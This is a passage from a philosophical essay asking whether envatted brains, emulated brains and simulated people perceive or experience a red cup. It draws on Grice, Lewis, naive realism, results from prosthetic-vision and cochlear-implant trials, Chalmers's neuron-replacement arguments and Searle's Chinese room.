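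Lewis's hardest case is the censor. A person's eye is working perfectly, and a red cup causes her to have an experience as of a red cup. A censor, either outside her or in her own brain, is ready to give her the same experience whatever is in front of her. Since the cup is red, the censor does nothing, but it would have intervened if the cup had been green. Lewis decides that she does not see, because she cannot tell a red cup from a green one.

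This is hard to accept, because the light, the eye and the brain are all doing what they do in anyone who sees. Lewis replies that the censor's inactivity is one of the causes of her experience. The censor would not have stayed inactive if the scene had been different, so we can't hold its inactivity fixed when we ask what would have happened. That explains why she fails the test, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the test is wrong. On Grice's account she probably does see the cup, because it contributes to her experience in the usual way. The paper *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* argues that a causal theory of perception should use a productive concept of causation instead of one on which causes make a difference to their effects. On a productive concept, the cup could cause her experience even though a different cup would not have changed it.

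### The cup as part of the experience

Grice and Lewis both treat the cup and the experience as separate but causally related. Naive realists deny that they are separate when a person really sees. Takuya Niikawa defines naive realism as the view that seeing an object in one's surroundings, with its visible properties, constitutes what it is like to have a veridical visual experience. On this view, the red cup is part of the woman's experience, rather as each partner is part of a waltz. She is not forming a representation of a scene or sensing something private in her own mind, so no hallucination could be an experience of the same kind.

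Naive realists are therefore usually disjunctivists. John McDowell, whose main concern is knowledge, holds that when it appears to someone that there is a red cup, either she is directly aware of the fact that there is one or it merely seems to her that there is. He thinks we should not analyse direct awareness as mere seeming with something added. M. G. F. Martin holds that the hallucination itself may have no character beyond the fact that the person cannot tell, by reflecting on it, that she is not really seeing.

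The standard objection appeals to artificial stimulation. Suppose a scientist reproduced in a blindfolded woman's brain exactly the activity that a red cup normally causes. She would have an experience as of a red cup. The same activity occurs when she looks at a real cup, so presumably the same experience does too, and the cup seems to add nothing to it. Martin can answer that if the hallucination is only a state she can't distinguish from seeing, we have to understand seeing first in order to understand the hallucination, so the hallucination can't make the cup redundant. This answer is consistent, but it requires us to accept that there is very little to say about what hallucinating is like.

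Some philosophers go further and hold that hallucinations lack visual phenomenology. Niikawa discusses two versions of this view, one due to Heather Logue and the other to Jérôme Dokic and Jean-Rémy Martin. William Fish makes a more restricted claim about pure hallucinations, which occur without any background experience of the world. *Do Visual Hallucinations Involve Perception* (Blog of the APA, 2018) quotes him as saying that these will not have a phenomenal character based on acquaintance. The same post mentions total hallucinations, in which a person hallucinates an entire scene unrelated to her surroundings. If there is no kitchen for a brain in a vat to see, its whole life in the vat is one long total hallucination. Anyone who thinks that hallucinations lack visual phenomenology would then have to deny that the brain has an experience as of a red cup, although the story is usually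 told on the assumption that it does.

### Who sees the red cup

The conditions that Grice, Lewis and naive realists set for perception all apply to beings that have experiences. Functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether an emulated or simulated brain has any, so the verdicts here rest on the assumption that it does.

The implant wearer passes Lewis's test, since he has a prosthetic eye of the sort Lewis describes. If the cup had been green, a good enough device would have given him an experience as of a green cup. The emulated brain with a camera passes too, with the small reservation that we have to count the camera as its eyes. Lewis's condition is about the scene before the eyes, and he left open whether someone could see a scene that was somewhere else. A naive realist can count both as seeing if the equipment puts them in contact with the cup. She might object that it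 only gives them a picture, but the definition of naive realism doesn't require her to.

Suppose a physical red cup stands on a bench beside the envatted brain. If the scientist paints it green, the brain's experience stays the same. The brain does not see that cup, and it has no other physical cup to see. But if the computer changes the virtual cup from red to green, it sends different signals, and the brain has an experience as of a green cup. If the virtual cup moves to the left, the brain seems to see it move to the left. The brain's experience depends on the virtual cup as closely as the woman's experience in the ordinary kitchen depends on her cup.

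The brain's experience depends on what the computer's circuits are doing, but it is doubtful that the brain sees those circuits, because its experience doesn't seem to match them. The experience inclines the brain to believe that something red and round is on a table, and the relevant circuits are neither red nor round. If a virtual cup counts as a red cup, this belief is true and the experience matches the scene, but if only a physical cup counts, the belief is false and the experience doesn't match. The signals and the pattern of dependence are the same in both cases. Whether the brain perceives the scene therefore depends on what its experiences and beliefs are about, which in turn depends on the nature of virtual objects.

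The scientist could also let the brain see a real kitchen without touching the brain, by feeding the computer live measurements from the kitchen so that the virtual cup turned green whenever the real one did. By Lewis's standard, the simulation would then be a prosthetic eye. If the computer instead replayed signals recorded from somebody else's morning, no cup on the table, real or virtual, would affect what the brain experienced.

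The simulated woman in the simulated kitchen likewise perceives the cup if the program computes the cup, calculates how light from it reaches her eyes, and then updates her brain accordingly. But a program could also compute her brain states first and draw a kitchen to fit them. She would then be like the man whose computer lights the screen to match his hallucinations. She would perceive the cup only in the first simulation, even though she might have the same experiences in both.

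Removing the base level doesn't change the relation between the virtual cup and her experience, and none of the three accounts mentions what lies beneath a perceiver's world. All three do require that world to contain objects, and Grice's and Lewis's also require the objects to cause things. If a world without a base level could not contain causes, she would fail Grice's and Lewis's tests for that reason.

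| Case | Cup in question | Grice's causal condition | Lewis's match and dependence | Naive realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant wearer | Physical | Sees, if the device works enough like an eye | Sees | Sees, if the device puts him in contact with the cup |
| Envatted brain | Physical | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see |
| Envatted brain | Virtual | Sees, if a virtual cup can act in the right way | Sees, if the virtual cup counts as a red cup | Sees, if the virtual cup really has visible properties |
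| Emulated brain with a camera | Physical | As for the implant wearer | Sees, if the camera counts as its eyes | As for the implant wearer |
| Simulated person | Physical | Does not see | Does not see | Does not see |
| Simulated person | Virtual | As for the envatted brain | As for the envatted brain, if the program computes the cup first | As for the envatted brain |
| Same person without a base level | Virtual | As with a base level, if the cup can cause anything | As with a base level, if the cup can cause anything | As with a base level, if there is a cup at all |

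### What people see and feel through electrodes

Working prosthetic eyes exist, though they are far cruder than the one in Lewis's example. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation of the visual cortex, describes a blind person who could move between objects in a room using a television camera and an implant with 64 electrodes. The best recent evidence comes from an implant in the eye. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 38 people, with a mean age of 79, who had lost their central vision because the light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina had died. Surgeons placed a chip two millimetres square, with 378 pixels, under the damaged area. A camera on a pair of glasses captures the scene, and the glasses project the processed image onto the chip in near-infrared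 light. Each pixel converts the light into electrical pulses that stimulate the surviving retinal cells.

The researchers tested 32 of the participants after a year; three others had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Twenty-six of the 32 (81 per cent) could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart than before the operation. The average gain with the glasses was about 24 letters. Without the glasses there was no change, so the device accounts for the improvement. Twenty-seven participants said they could read letters, numbers or words with it at home. Nineteen people had a total of 26 serious adverse events, though most of the events resolved within two months. A questionnaire about daily life showed no change in behaviour. The trial had no control group, and its sponsor, Science Corporation, analysed the data.

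Comparing what people can see with and without the device helps show whether the device is responsible. *The unexpected sight* describes a man in a different trial who had been completely blind for more than three years and recovered some natural sight after researchers began stimulating his visual cortex. He could read large characters and words. If the researchers had tested him only with the stimulation on, they might have attributed his natural sight to the electrodes.

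Reading is a good approximation to Lewis's test. To read a chart, a person must have different experiences when looking at different letters, and those experiences must match the letters well enough for her to name them. By this standard the participants in the PRIMA trial see the letters, although only coarsely and in a small part of the visual field. Many of them used the zoom, which could enlarge the image up to twelve times, so the letters may have looked bigger than they were. They can still count as seeing the letters, since Grice points out that we can see things through distorting spectacles. The participants might do less well with the red cup, because the system controls brightness by varying pulse length, and Holz and colleagues describe no separate signal for colour. Through the implant alone, a wearer might notice that someone had moved the cup but not that someone had swapped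 it for a green one of the same brightness.

An earlier chip was tested on a task closer to seeing a cup on a table. According to *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters*, three blind people with a chip of 1,500 light-sensitive elements could locate bright objects on a dark table, and one of them could name a fork or a knife. The eye's own lens projected the scene onto the chip, so it needed no camera and replaced even less of the ordinary process of seeing than PRIMA does.

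The PRIMA trial also included a test that bears on virtual objects. To measure the sharpness of the artificial vision alone, the researchers bypassed the camera and displayed rings with a gap in them directly on the glasses. The participants performed about as well as the pixel size allowed. Most people would say that the participants saw the rings, in the way we see a letter on a screen. A Thomist could point out that the glasses still projected real light onto the chip, but the computer supplied the shape, and the participants needed no physical ring to tell the shapes apart.

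Stimulating the brain directly can produce visual experience without light. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a person who had electrodes implanted in her visual cortex, at the back of the brain. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* identifies her as a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. Stimulation through 88 of the 96 electrodes made her see phosphenes, which are spots of light not caused by anything in front of the eyes. Electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate spots. After training, she recognised letters such as I, L and C, and located objects with complete accuracy. Surgeons removed the array after six months, as planned for this exploratory study of a single person.

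When the researchers chose the pattern of stimulation themselves, she had a visual experience of an L, for example, with no L in the room, so on all three accounts this was not perception. She had no other sight to form a background to the experience, so it comes close to what Fish calls a pure hallucination. It is also awkward for anyone who thinks that hallucinations have no visual phenomenology. Their possible reply, that she only believed she was having a visual experience, is a strained description of someone who could tell which letter the researchers were "drawing".

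Once a camera controls the electrodes, a person's phosphenes depend on what is in front of them. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that blind people could find external objects by moving their heads while a system modelled on the retina turned the scene into stimulation. It adds that the evidence is still mainly for recognising simple shapes and letters and for locating objects. These people can tell only a few groups of scenes apart, so they are probably among Lewis's borderline cases.

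Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with touch in *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*. They worked with three men who had paralysis in all four limbs and electrodes in the part of the cortex that processes touch. A tablet showed a picture of a cat, an apple, a towel, a piece of toast or a key. When a man touched the picture with his left hand, the electrodes gave him sensations in his right. He could adjust four properties of the stimulation until the sensation felt as much like the object as he could make it, though he didn't know which control did what. One man said the cat had a "smooth silkiness" and even some warmth.

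The researchers then replayed the sensations without the pictures and asked the men to identify the objects. Guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Two of the men were right 36 and 37 per cent of the time, and the third, who had spent much less time adjusting the settings, did no better than chance. All three were at chance when they tried again between three and 17 weeks later, with sensations saved from earlier sessions. The two more successful men did better at telling soft objects from hard ones. Still, the sensations alone conveyed far less than the men's descriptions suggest, and much of the silkiness of the cat may have come from the picture.

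*Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* compared such sensations with real touch. Three people with spinal injuries felt a press on a part of the hand that still had feeling, then judged which of two kinds of stimulation was more like it. Stimulation that imitated natural brain activity felt closer on 32 per cent of the electrodes. The objection to naive realism rests on the premise that natural activity is reproduced exactly, and this stimulation fell some way short of that.

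### Hearing for the first time

These studies hardly test the claim in Kemple's Lyceum Institute essay that stimulation only calls up what the brain has already experienced, because the participants had lost a sense they once had. The participants in the PRIMA trial had read for most of their lives. The men in the touch study had vivid memories of how cats and towels feel, and they adjusted the stimulation until it matched those memories. The two recipients of a cortical implant in *The Role of Scalp EEG Recordings During Cortical Visual Prosthesis Testing* could both see earlier in life. These results are compatible with Kemple's claim but don't establish it.

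Children born deaf provide a better test. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, turns it into electrical pulses, and delivers these to the auditory nerve through electrodes in the inner ear. Surgeons routinely give implants to children born profoundly deaf, often before the age of two. Many of these children learn to understand speech and to talk, though results vary a good deal and children who receive an implant early tend to do better. They had never heard a voice before, so if stimulation could evoke only what a brain had already experienced, their implants should have given them nothing to hear.

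The child's first sound may not come from any object around her. When audiologists set up an implant, they commonly send pulses from a computer to one electrode at a time and watch whether the child reacts. If she does, a machine has given her a kind of experience she has never had before. This ordinary part of treatment is close to the experiment that Kemple doubted would be ethical.

Kemple might reply that the child had already felt vibrations and watched lips move. But a Thomist cannot easily say that touch or sight supplied her with sounds, because on Poinsot's account sound reaches us through hearing alone. A better reply is that some children born deaf have a little hearing before the operation, so their brains may have retained something, though this does not help with children who had none. One could also question whether a toddler who turns her head experiences sound, since she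 can't tell us what it is like, but that doubt applies equally to toddlers who hear normally.

Kemple's claim about retained experience therefore looks false as a general claim about stimulation, but a weaker claim survives. Apart from a few test pulses, the sounds that children with implants learn to recognize come from real people, dogs and doors, which they can also see and touch. Nobody has raised a child whose every sensation came from a computer. Cochlear implants show that a new sense can begin with artificial signals, but not that a whole mind could develop from signals that never had a real source.

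For the same reason, implants do not refute O'Malley's view that sensing is a relation to a physically present thing. Someone reading an eye chart through PRIMA has a chart in front of him, and a child with a cochlear implant hears her mother because her mother is speaking. A Thomist who allows cameras and wires to be part of the medium would expect this. He can say that the woman with phosphenes was not sensing an L when there was no L, and Grice and Lewis would agree. Her case is evidence that visual experience does not need a matching object to be present, which he had already accepted in his own way because of Poinsot's demons. Since everyone with an implant has a living brain, this evidence does not show whether a computer could have the experience at all.

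## The functionalist case that a faithful simulation would have experience

Surgeons have connected implants only to living nervous systems, so the claim that a computer could have an experience as of a red cup needs an argument. Functionalists hold that what makes a state an experience of that kind is its causal role, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) breaks down into relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour. On this view, whether a computer could have the experience depends on whether anything inside it could play the same causal role as the woman's experience in the kitchen.

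### The role of seeing a red cup

Written out for the woman in the kitchen, the role would look something like this:

- Inputs: light from a red cup on the table reaches her open eyes.
- Links to other states: the experience tends to make her believe that there is a red cup on the table. If she wants coffee, it helps to produce an intention to pick the cup up. It leads her to expect that the cup will look larger as she walks towards it, and to judge that its colour is closer to a tomato's than to a lemon's. If she turns her attention to the experience itself, she comes to believe that she is having it.
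- Outputs: she reaches to the right place with her hand open to the right width, and says "the red one" when someone asks which cup is hers.

Each of these links depends on her other mental states. If she thinks somebody has fitted a red light bulb, the cup may look red to her without her believing it is red. If she is hiding from a burglar, she will leave the cup on the table. Functionalists therefore define perceptions, beliefs and desires together, by a theory of how they interact to produce behaviour. A creature has perceptions, beliefs and desires if something inside it works in the way the theory describes.

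Colour is the hardest part of the role to specify, because a green cup would lead to much the same reaching and drinking. One strategy gives each colour experience a position in a "quality space", a map of the similarities and differences that a person finds among her experiences. The experience of a very reddish orange, for example, is partly defined by her tendency to judge it more like red than like orange. Critics reply that the role may still leave out what red looks like, because two people might make all the same comparisons even though one experiences green whenever the other experiences red.

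### Narrow and wide roles

The role as listed begins with a cup and ends with a hand closing round it. This is a wide role, because it includes things outside the body. A narrow role would begin with activity in the woman's retina and end with signals to her muscles. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories of these types "long-arm" and "short-arm".)

The envatted brain fills the narrow role because its living neurons receive the usual signals and respond in the usual way. The simulated woman fills it too if we describe the role abstractly, as a pattern of signals arriving, changing other states and leading to further signals. A description that mentions human retinal cells and motor neurons excludes her, but it also excludes octopuses. A functionalist needs a description loose enough to include her that still excludes things with no mind. A loose enough description might include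 the economy of Bolivia, an example from the philosopher Ned Block.

The wide role requires a cup. If a virtual cup counts, the simulated woman fills this role too, because the cup affects her eyes and her hand affects the cup. If the cup must be physical, neither she nor the envatted brain fills it. The emulated brain with a camera has a physical cup to look at, but it can't pick the cup up without an arm.

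A functionalist can say that having the experience means filling the narrow role, and that seeing the cup means filling the wide one. A faithful simulation would then be enough for the experience, but whether anyone saw a cup would remain open. Anyone who defined the experience itself by the wide role would have to accept that the envatted brain's experience might differ in kind from the woman's, even though the two were the same from the nerve endings inwards. Disjunctivists already accept something like this, but most functionalists would rather not.

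### Perceiving as inference

Functionalists can leave it to psychologists and neuroscientists to describe how signals from the retina lead to beliefs. One prominent proposal is predictive processing, which develops Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea that perceiving is unconscious inference. On this account, the brain maintains a model of what is probably out there, and what a person sees is the brain's best current guess. The brain uses the model to predict signals from the senses. When the signals differ from the prediction, the difference, called prediction error, goes back to the parts of the brain that made the prediction, and they revise the model. Errors change the model more when the signal is reliable, so a glimpse at dusk changes it less than a clear view at noon.

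An ideal guesser would revise the model by Bayes's theorem, which tells us how probable a hypothesis is once some evidence has come in. Suppose that before the woman looks at the table, the probability that a red cup is there is 0.2. If there is a cup, the chance that her eyes send a certain signal is 0.9. If there isn't, the chance is 0.1, because a red napkin or a trick of the light sometimes produces the same signal. When the signal arrives, the probability of a cup becomes:

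(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

In a hypothetical thousand mornings, there is a cup on 200, and the signal arrives on 180 of those. It also arrives on 80 of the 800 mornings without a cup. There is therefore a cup on 180 of the 260 mornings with a signal, or about 69 per cent. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise the probability of a cup to about 95 per cent. If no signal arrived, the probability would fall from the initial 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The cycle of prediction and correction could bring the brain close to the same answers without neurons doing the calculation explicitly.

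A program that simulated the woman's brain would go through the same cycle and also arrive at 0.69. Whether the computer really performs an inference, or only does something we can describe as one, depends on what counts as running a computation. Even if it does perform an inference, it doesn't follow that the program perceives a cup. Few people think email filters perceive spam, though some filters use Bayes's theorem to estimate the probability that a message is spam.

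We can conclude that the simulated woman perceives a cup only if there is a cup in her world and her signals depend on it closely enough to pass Lewis's test. The hypothesis whose probability the program raises to 0.69 must also be about a cup, not just whatever produces the signal. The arithmetic can't establish any of this, because it also gives 0.69 on the 80 mornings when there is a signal but no cup.

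We would also have to assume that a system performing the inference has experience, and people who accept predictive processing disagree about that. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, lists the neuroscientist Anil Seth, one of the best-known defenders of the predictive account, among those who think the physical details of living brains play an important role in consciousness.

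### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Block imagined the population of China exchanging messages by satellite in exactly the pattern in which a brain's neurons exchange signals. He thought it absurd that this would produce an experience beyond those of the people taking part. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replied that it seems just as absurd that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. He therefore looked for an argument to settle the matter, since intuition could not.

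Chalmers defines functional organisation precisely. A description of it specifies how many components a system has, how many states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the present states of all the components. It also specifies how the outputs depend on the components, but not what the components are. Chalmers wants the description to be fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough for a human being. He claims that experience is an organisational invariant, meaning that any two systems that share such an organisation and are in corresponding states have the same kind of experience.

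The first of his two thought experiments concerns whether there is any experience at all. ("Qualia" are the qualities of experience, such as how red looks.)

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has exactly the functional organisation of a conscious person but has no experience.
2. There could then be a series of systems leading from the person to Robot. In the first, a chip has taken the place of a single neuron. In each later one, chips have taken the place of a few more. Every chip has the same effects on its neighbours as the neuron it replaced, so the organisation never changes.
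3. The person has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series experience must either vanish at a single step or fade.
4. If it vanishes at a single step, exchanging one neuron for a chip destroys a whole field of experience.
5. If it fades, then somewhere in the middle there is a rational, attentive being who is wrong about almost everything it is experiencing.
6. Both possibilities are very implausible, so Robot probably has experience after all.

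Chalmers finds a sudden loss of experience implausible because a surgeon could then switch the person's experience on and off by swapping a single neuron for a chip and back, or perhaps by swapping only a few of the neuron's molecules. No known fundamental law contains such a jump.

Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, whose brain is about half silicon, at a basketball game. The players wear bright red and yellow. Joe says so, and can tell apart as many shades as anybody else in the crowd. But if experience fades along the series, he is experiencing something like pale pink and murky brown, and the noise he complains about is only a distant rumble to him. He can't notice this, because noticing would change how his brain works, and it works exactly as it did before. This differs from falling asleep, when our experience dims but we also stop answering questions and catching balls.

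John Searle, who thinks that experience depends on the biology of the brain, suggested that the patient might notice himself going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice report a red object. Chalmers answers that this patient has acquired a belief, a desire and a feeling of amazement that nothing in his brain could correspond to, because the remaining neurons are working as they always did and Searle would hardly attribute these states to the chips. This seems right as long as a change in belief requires some change in how the brain works.

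The fading argument shows at most that Robot has some experience. It might still see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers's other thought experiment, about "dancing" qualia, is meant to rule this out. If the experience changes from red to blue over the whole series, it must change noticeably within some tenth of the series, because ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between red and blue. So two systems in the series have noticeably different experiences but differ in at most a tenth of their parts. Now a surgeon installs the second system's silicon circuit in the first as a backup, with a switch between it and the original neurons. Each time someone flips the switch, the person's experience of an apple on the desk changes from red to blue or back again, yet the person notices nothing, even while looking straight at the apple.

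Chalmers concludes that, as a law of nature, experience comes with the organisation of a system. He doesn't claim to have proved that Joe or a Robot without experience could never exist, since there is no contradiction in the idea of either, and he thinks that experience may be something more than a system's organisation.

Robot is still a body with chips in its head, but the simulated woman is a program. Chalmers tries to close this gap by varying the thought experiment. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one, then take on each other's jobs and record each component's state on paper, until a single clerk was doing all the work. He argues that if the marks on paper preserve the causal organisation, the system still has the experience, although the clerk doesn't. A computer that updates millions of simulated neurons in its memory does much the same work as the clerk. This is the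 least intuitive part of the case, and it relies entirely on the claim that causal organisation survives the move to paper or memory.

### Whether Joe could be wrong about his own experience

Patients with Anton's syndrome, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, are blind but insist that they can see. They describe rooms they cannot see and make excuses when they walk into the furniture. If they can be mistaken about having any visual experience, perhaps Joe can be mistaken about how vivid his is.

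Chalmers replies that these patients are not fully rational, since whatever produces their beliefs has been damaged. He claims only that a rational being whose thinking is unimpaired could not be so mistaken, and Joe reasons as well as anybody. This reply has some merit, because a doctor can discover Anton's syndrome when the patient collides with things, whereas Joe could catch a ball. The syndrome shows that experience and belief can stop matching when the brain's organisation changes, but Chalmers's argument only requires that they keep matching while it stays the same.

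Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Block objects to the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe, because he thinks a person whose introspection gets everything wrong has something wrong with him by any natural standard. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only because he counts any system with intact functional organisation as healthy, and whether functional organisation is all that matters is the point in dispute. Mogensen finds the objection understandable, but he wouldn't be surprised if someone could repair Chalmers's argument, since Joe's situation is obviously bizarre.

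The disagreement is about how far we should trust introspection in a brain that contains chips. Anyone who doubts that silicon can support experience already believes that Robot would sincerely report vivid colours and be wrong. Chalmers thinks we can accept this of Robot, since on this view it has no conscious subject to be mistaken, but not of Joe, who is conscious. The sceptic can answer that Joe's reports and Robot's have the same kind of cause, so if Robot's are worthless as evidence, it is not clear why Joe's should be much better.

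Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to the dancing argument. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change in experience if what returns to the front of the brain is exactly the same after the switch as before. In 1995, Chalmers thought the dancing argument was the more powerful of the two, but according to Mogensen, he now prefers the fading argument.

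Mogensen's own objection doesn't require Joe to be wrong about anything. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across large parts of a living brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still brain activity. He compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. Halfway through, there may be no fact of the matter about whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is certainly not a bronze of anybody else. Similarly, there may be no fact of the matter about whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he certainly doesn't have a pale one. On this view, experience neither fades in Chalmers's sense nor stops at a definite step, so Chalmers's argument omits a third possibility.

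This reply requires borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers and many others think impossible. It also requires experience to depend on the whole pattern of activity. Suppose a surgeon replaces only the neurons that handle vision. If each part of the brain produced its own part of the experience, Joe would now lack visual experience without noticing, and the original argument would apply. Mogensen says that visual and auditory experience are either both present or both absent, because each is conscious only as part of the whole. Chalmers accepts a version of this claim, with some reservations, so he cannot easily object to it. Those who reject it often believe that activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, whether or not the person can report it. But then experience and introspection can fail to match in a healthy brain, which Chalmers denied.

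Mogensen has therefore shown that someone with a biological theory of consciousness can consistently resist the argument, though he hasn't shown, or claimed to show, that silicon lacks experience. The argument still gives a reason to think that material makes no difference, but only to those who trust introspection as far as Chalmers does and think that Joe either has an experience or has none.

### Whether a chip could do what a neuron does

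All this assumes that a chip can replace a neuron without disturbing anything else. Godfrey-Smith doubts it. Neurons send each other spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, but the brain also has slower rhythms, produced as ions move back and forth across cell membranes in amounts too small to set off a spike. These rhythms extend over large regions, and electrodes on the scalp can detect them. Drawing on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies the brains of flies, Godfrey-Smith suggests that the rhythms make some spikes more likely and others less so, and that spikes also alter the rhythms. A neuron may work with different groups of cells depending on exactly when it fires. He bets that both the spikes and the rhythms are part of the basis of experience. A chip that copied only the spikes would omit the neuron's contribution to the rhythms.

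He concludes that replacement would change how the brain works and, at least in tiny ways, how the person behaves. A hand might move a millimetre further, or a word might come a millisecond later. Because both would change, he sees no reason to believe that experience would stay the same. He thinks it could change "first a little, then a lot", and that the changes might include fading.

Chalmers anticipated part of this in 1995. He wrote that if silicon cannot do what neurons do, then no silicon system has our organisation, and his principle does not apply to silicon. He also allowed that if glial cells turned out to matter, they too would be components that needed replacing, and he could say the same of the rhythms. These replies protect the principle but make it less useful. As Mogensen points out, the principle is consistent with only living tissue being able to have the organisation of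 a brain, and in that case we could conclude nothing from it about simulated people.

In his 2024 reply, Chalmers therefore applies his humanlike standard to replacement too, so the person's behaviour may change a little as long as there are no huge anomalies, such as reports that experience is fading. He adds that a simulation of the rhythms does more than describe them, because the parts of a computer really affect one another, and their interactions can have the same structure of oscillation. He and Godfrey-Smith disagree about how abstractly we can describe that structure before we leave out what matters for experience.

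The looser standard makes the argument more realistic but also weaker. In the original version, Joe couldn't notice any fading because nothing in his brain worked differently. If his brain now works slightly differently, his experience could differ too. Chalmers can answer that the difference need be no greater than the moment-to-moment variation biological noise causes in all of us, and nobody thinks that noise makes our experience fade. But noise only shifts the timing of processes that still occur, whereas chips that copied only spikes would remove the rhythms altogether.

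A designer could make chips that move ions as neurons do, and would probably have to, because the neighbouring neurons would otherwise stop working properly. But a simulated brain has no neighbouring tissue to keep working, and its ions exist only as numbers that the program updates. Godfrey-Smith argues that computing the values of an oscillation is not the same as having one. This is a version of Searle's objection that a simulation of a thing need not be an instance of it. The replacement argument doesn't answer that objection, because it starts with parts that actually do what neurons do.

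Chalmers suspects that surgeons may be replacing neurons within a few decades, and that we will then have evidence about whether experience survives the replacement. If patients said their world was growing dim, that would count heavily in favour of the biological view. If they said nothing had changed, that would satisfy a functionalist but could be weaker evidence, since a sceptic would reply that a patient whose brain had the same organisation would say so in any case.

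In his rejoinder, *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) says he aimed to show that the main reasons people give for substrate independence are not good ones. He has not tried to prove substrate independence false, and he puts the probability that a simulation could produce roughly humanlike experience at about 10 per cent.

### Analogue brains and digital computers

Summers and Arvan object that Bostrom takes substrate independence as given, and they offer two reasons to doubt it. The first is that brains may not be digital. Spikes of different sizes can have different effects, so treating a spike as a 1 and its absence as a 0, as neuroscientists used to, leaves out information. Neurons also influence one another at a distance through continuously varying electric fields. Summers and Arvan compare a mercury thermometer, which measures temperature by the mercury's expansion, with a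 digital one, which assigns numbers to temperatures and contains nothing that expands. A digital simulation of a brain might similarly represent the brain's continuous quantities without having them.

The brain's use of continuous quantities is a weak objection on its own. A digital computer can approximate a continuous quantity as closely as we like, and the brain's own noise limits how close the approximation would need to be. The comparison with a mercury thermometer can also support the functionalist, since a digital thermometer has no mercury but still measures temperature. A functionalist will say that experience is more like measuring temperature than like the expansion of mercury.

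Their other reason is that what a computer is made of may affect whether a simulation has experience. Panpsychists hold that consciousness, or something from which it is built, is a basic feature of matter like mass or charge. Panqualityists hold that qualities such as redness are present in physical things, and that conscious beings become aware of them. On either view, experience may depend on how a brain handles these features, and a computer made of different matter might handle them wrongly. The simulated woman would then have no experience, or only an incoherent jumble. An analogue computer might do better, but Summers and Arvan suspect that one that reproduced everything relevant would just be a brain.

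Summers and Arvan don't commit themselves to either view, and they allow that substrate independence might be true even if one of those views is correct. Chalmers, for example, has defended versions of both while arguing that experience follows organisation. So Summers and Arvan have given grounds for not taking substrate independence for granted, which is all they set out to do against Bostrom, but they haven't given much reason to think it is false.

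### Experience without perception

If the replacement argument succeeds, Robot has the same experience of the basketball game as the person it copies, and most people would add that it sees the players. But it sees them because Chalmers leaves it in a working body at a real game. If someone moved the silicon brain to a vat and sent it the same signals, its organisation would be unchanged, so by his principle it would still have an experience as of red and yellow shirts, even though there would be no physical players for it to see.

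The emulated brain with a camera is in the same position as Robot at the game, and if it has experience, it can see the cup in front of the camera. The simulated woman is in the same position as the silicon brain in the vat. If the argument extends from chips to programs, she has an experience as of a red cup, and she would have it even if the program fed her recorded signals and computed no cup. Her organisation is the same whether the computer rests on a base level or on further simulations, so a functionalist has no reason to deny her the experience in either case, provided that a computer resting on further simulations could exist and cause anything to happen.

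## When a simulation of a thing is also an instance of it

A simulated storm isn't a storm and gets nobody wet, but a simulated pocket calculator really does calculate. If someone enters 17 × 23, it displays 391, and they can rely on that answer when they do their accounts. Functionalists need experience to be more like calculation than like rain if they are to conclude that the woman in the simulated kitchen has experience. Otherwise, they could be right about silicon chips in a human head and still be wrong about her.

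### Fires, rainstorms and water pipes

Searle (1980) gives the best-known version of the comparison in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench us, so he asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He thinks people who do are confusing simulation with duplication, because a computer only follows a program that turns inputs into outputs, whether it is simulating rain or love.

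Searle had a separate argument for this conclusion. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book in English that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to those that come in. He knows no Chinese and recognises the characters only by their shapes. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still has no idea what they mean. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

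In the reply closest to the case of the simulated woman, the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle responds by replacing the room with a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to open, and the right Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone suggests that they understand it together, Searle answers that the man could in principle memorise the whole arrangement and work through the firings in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

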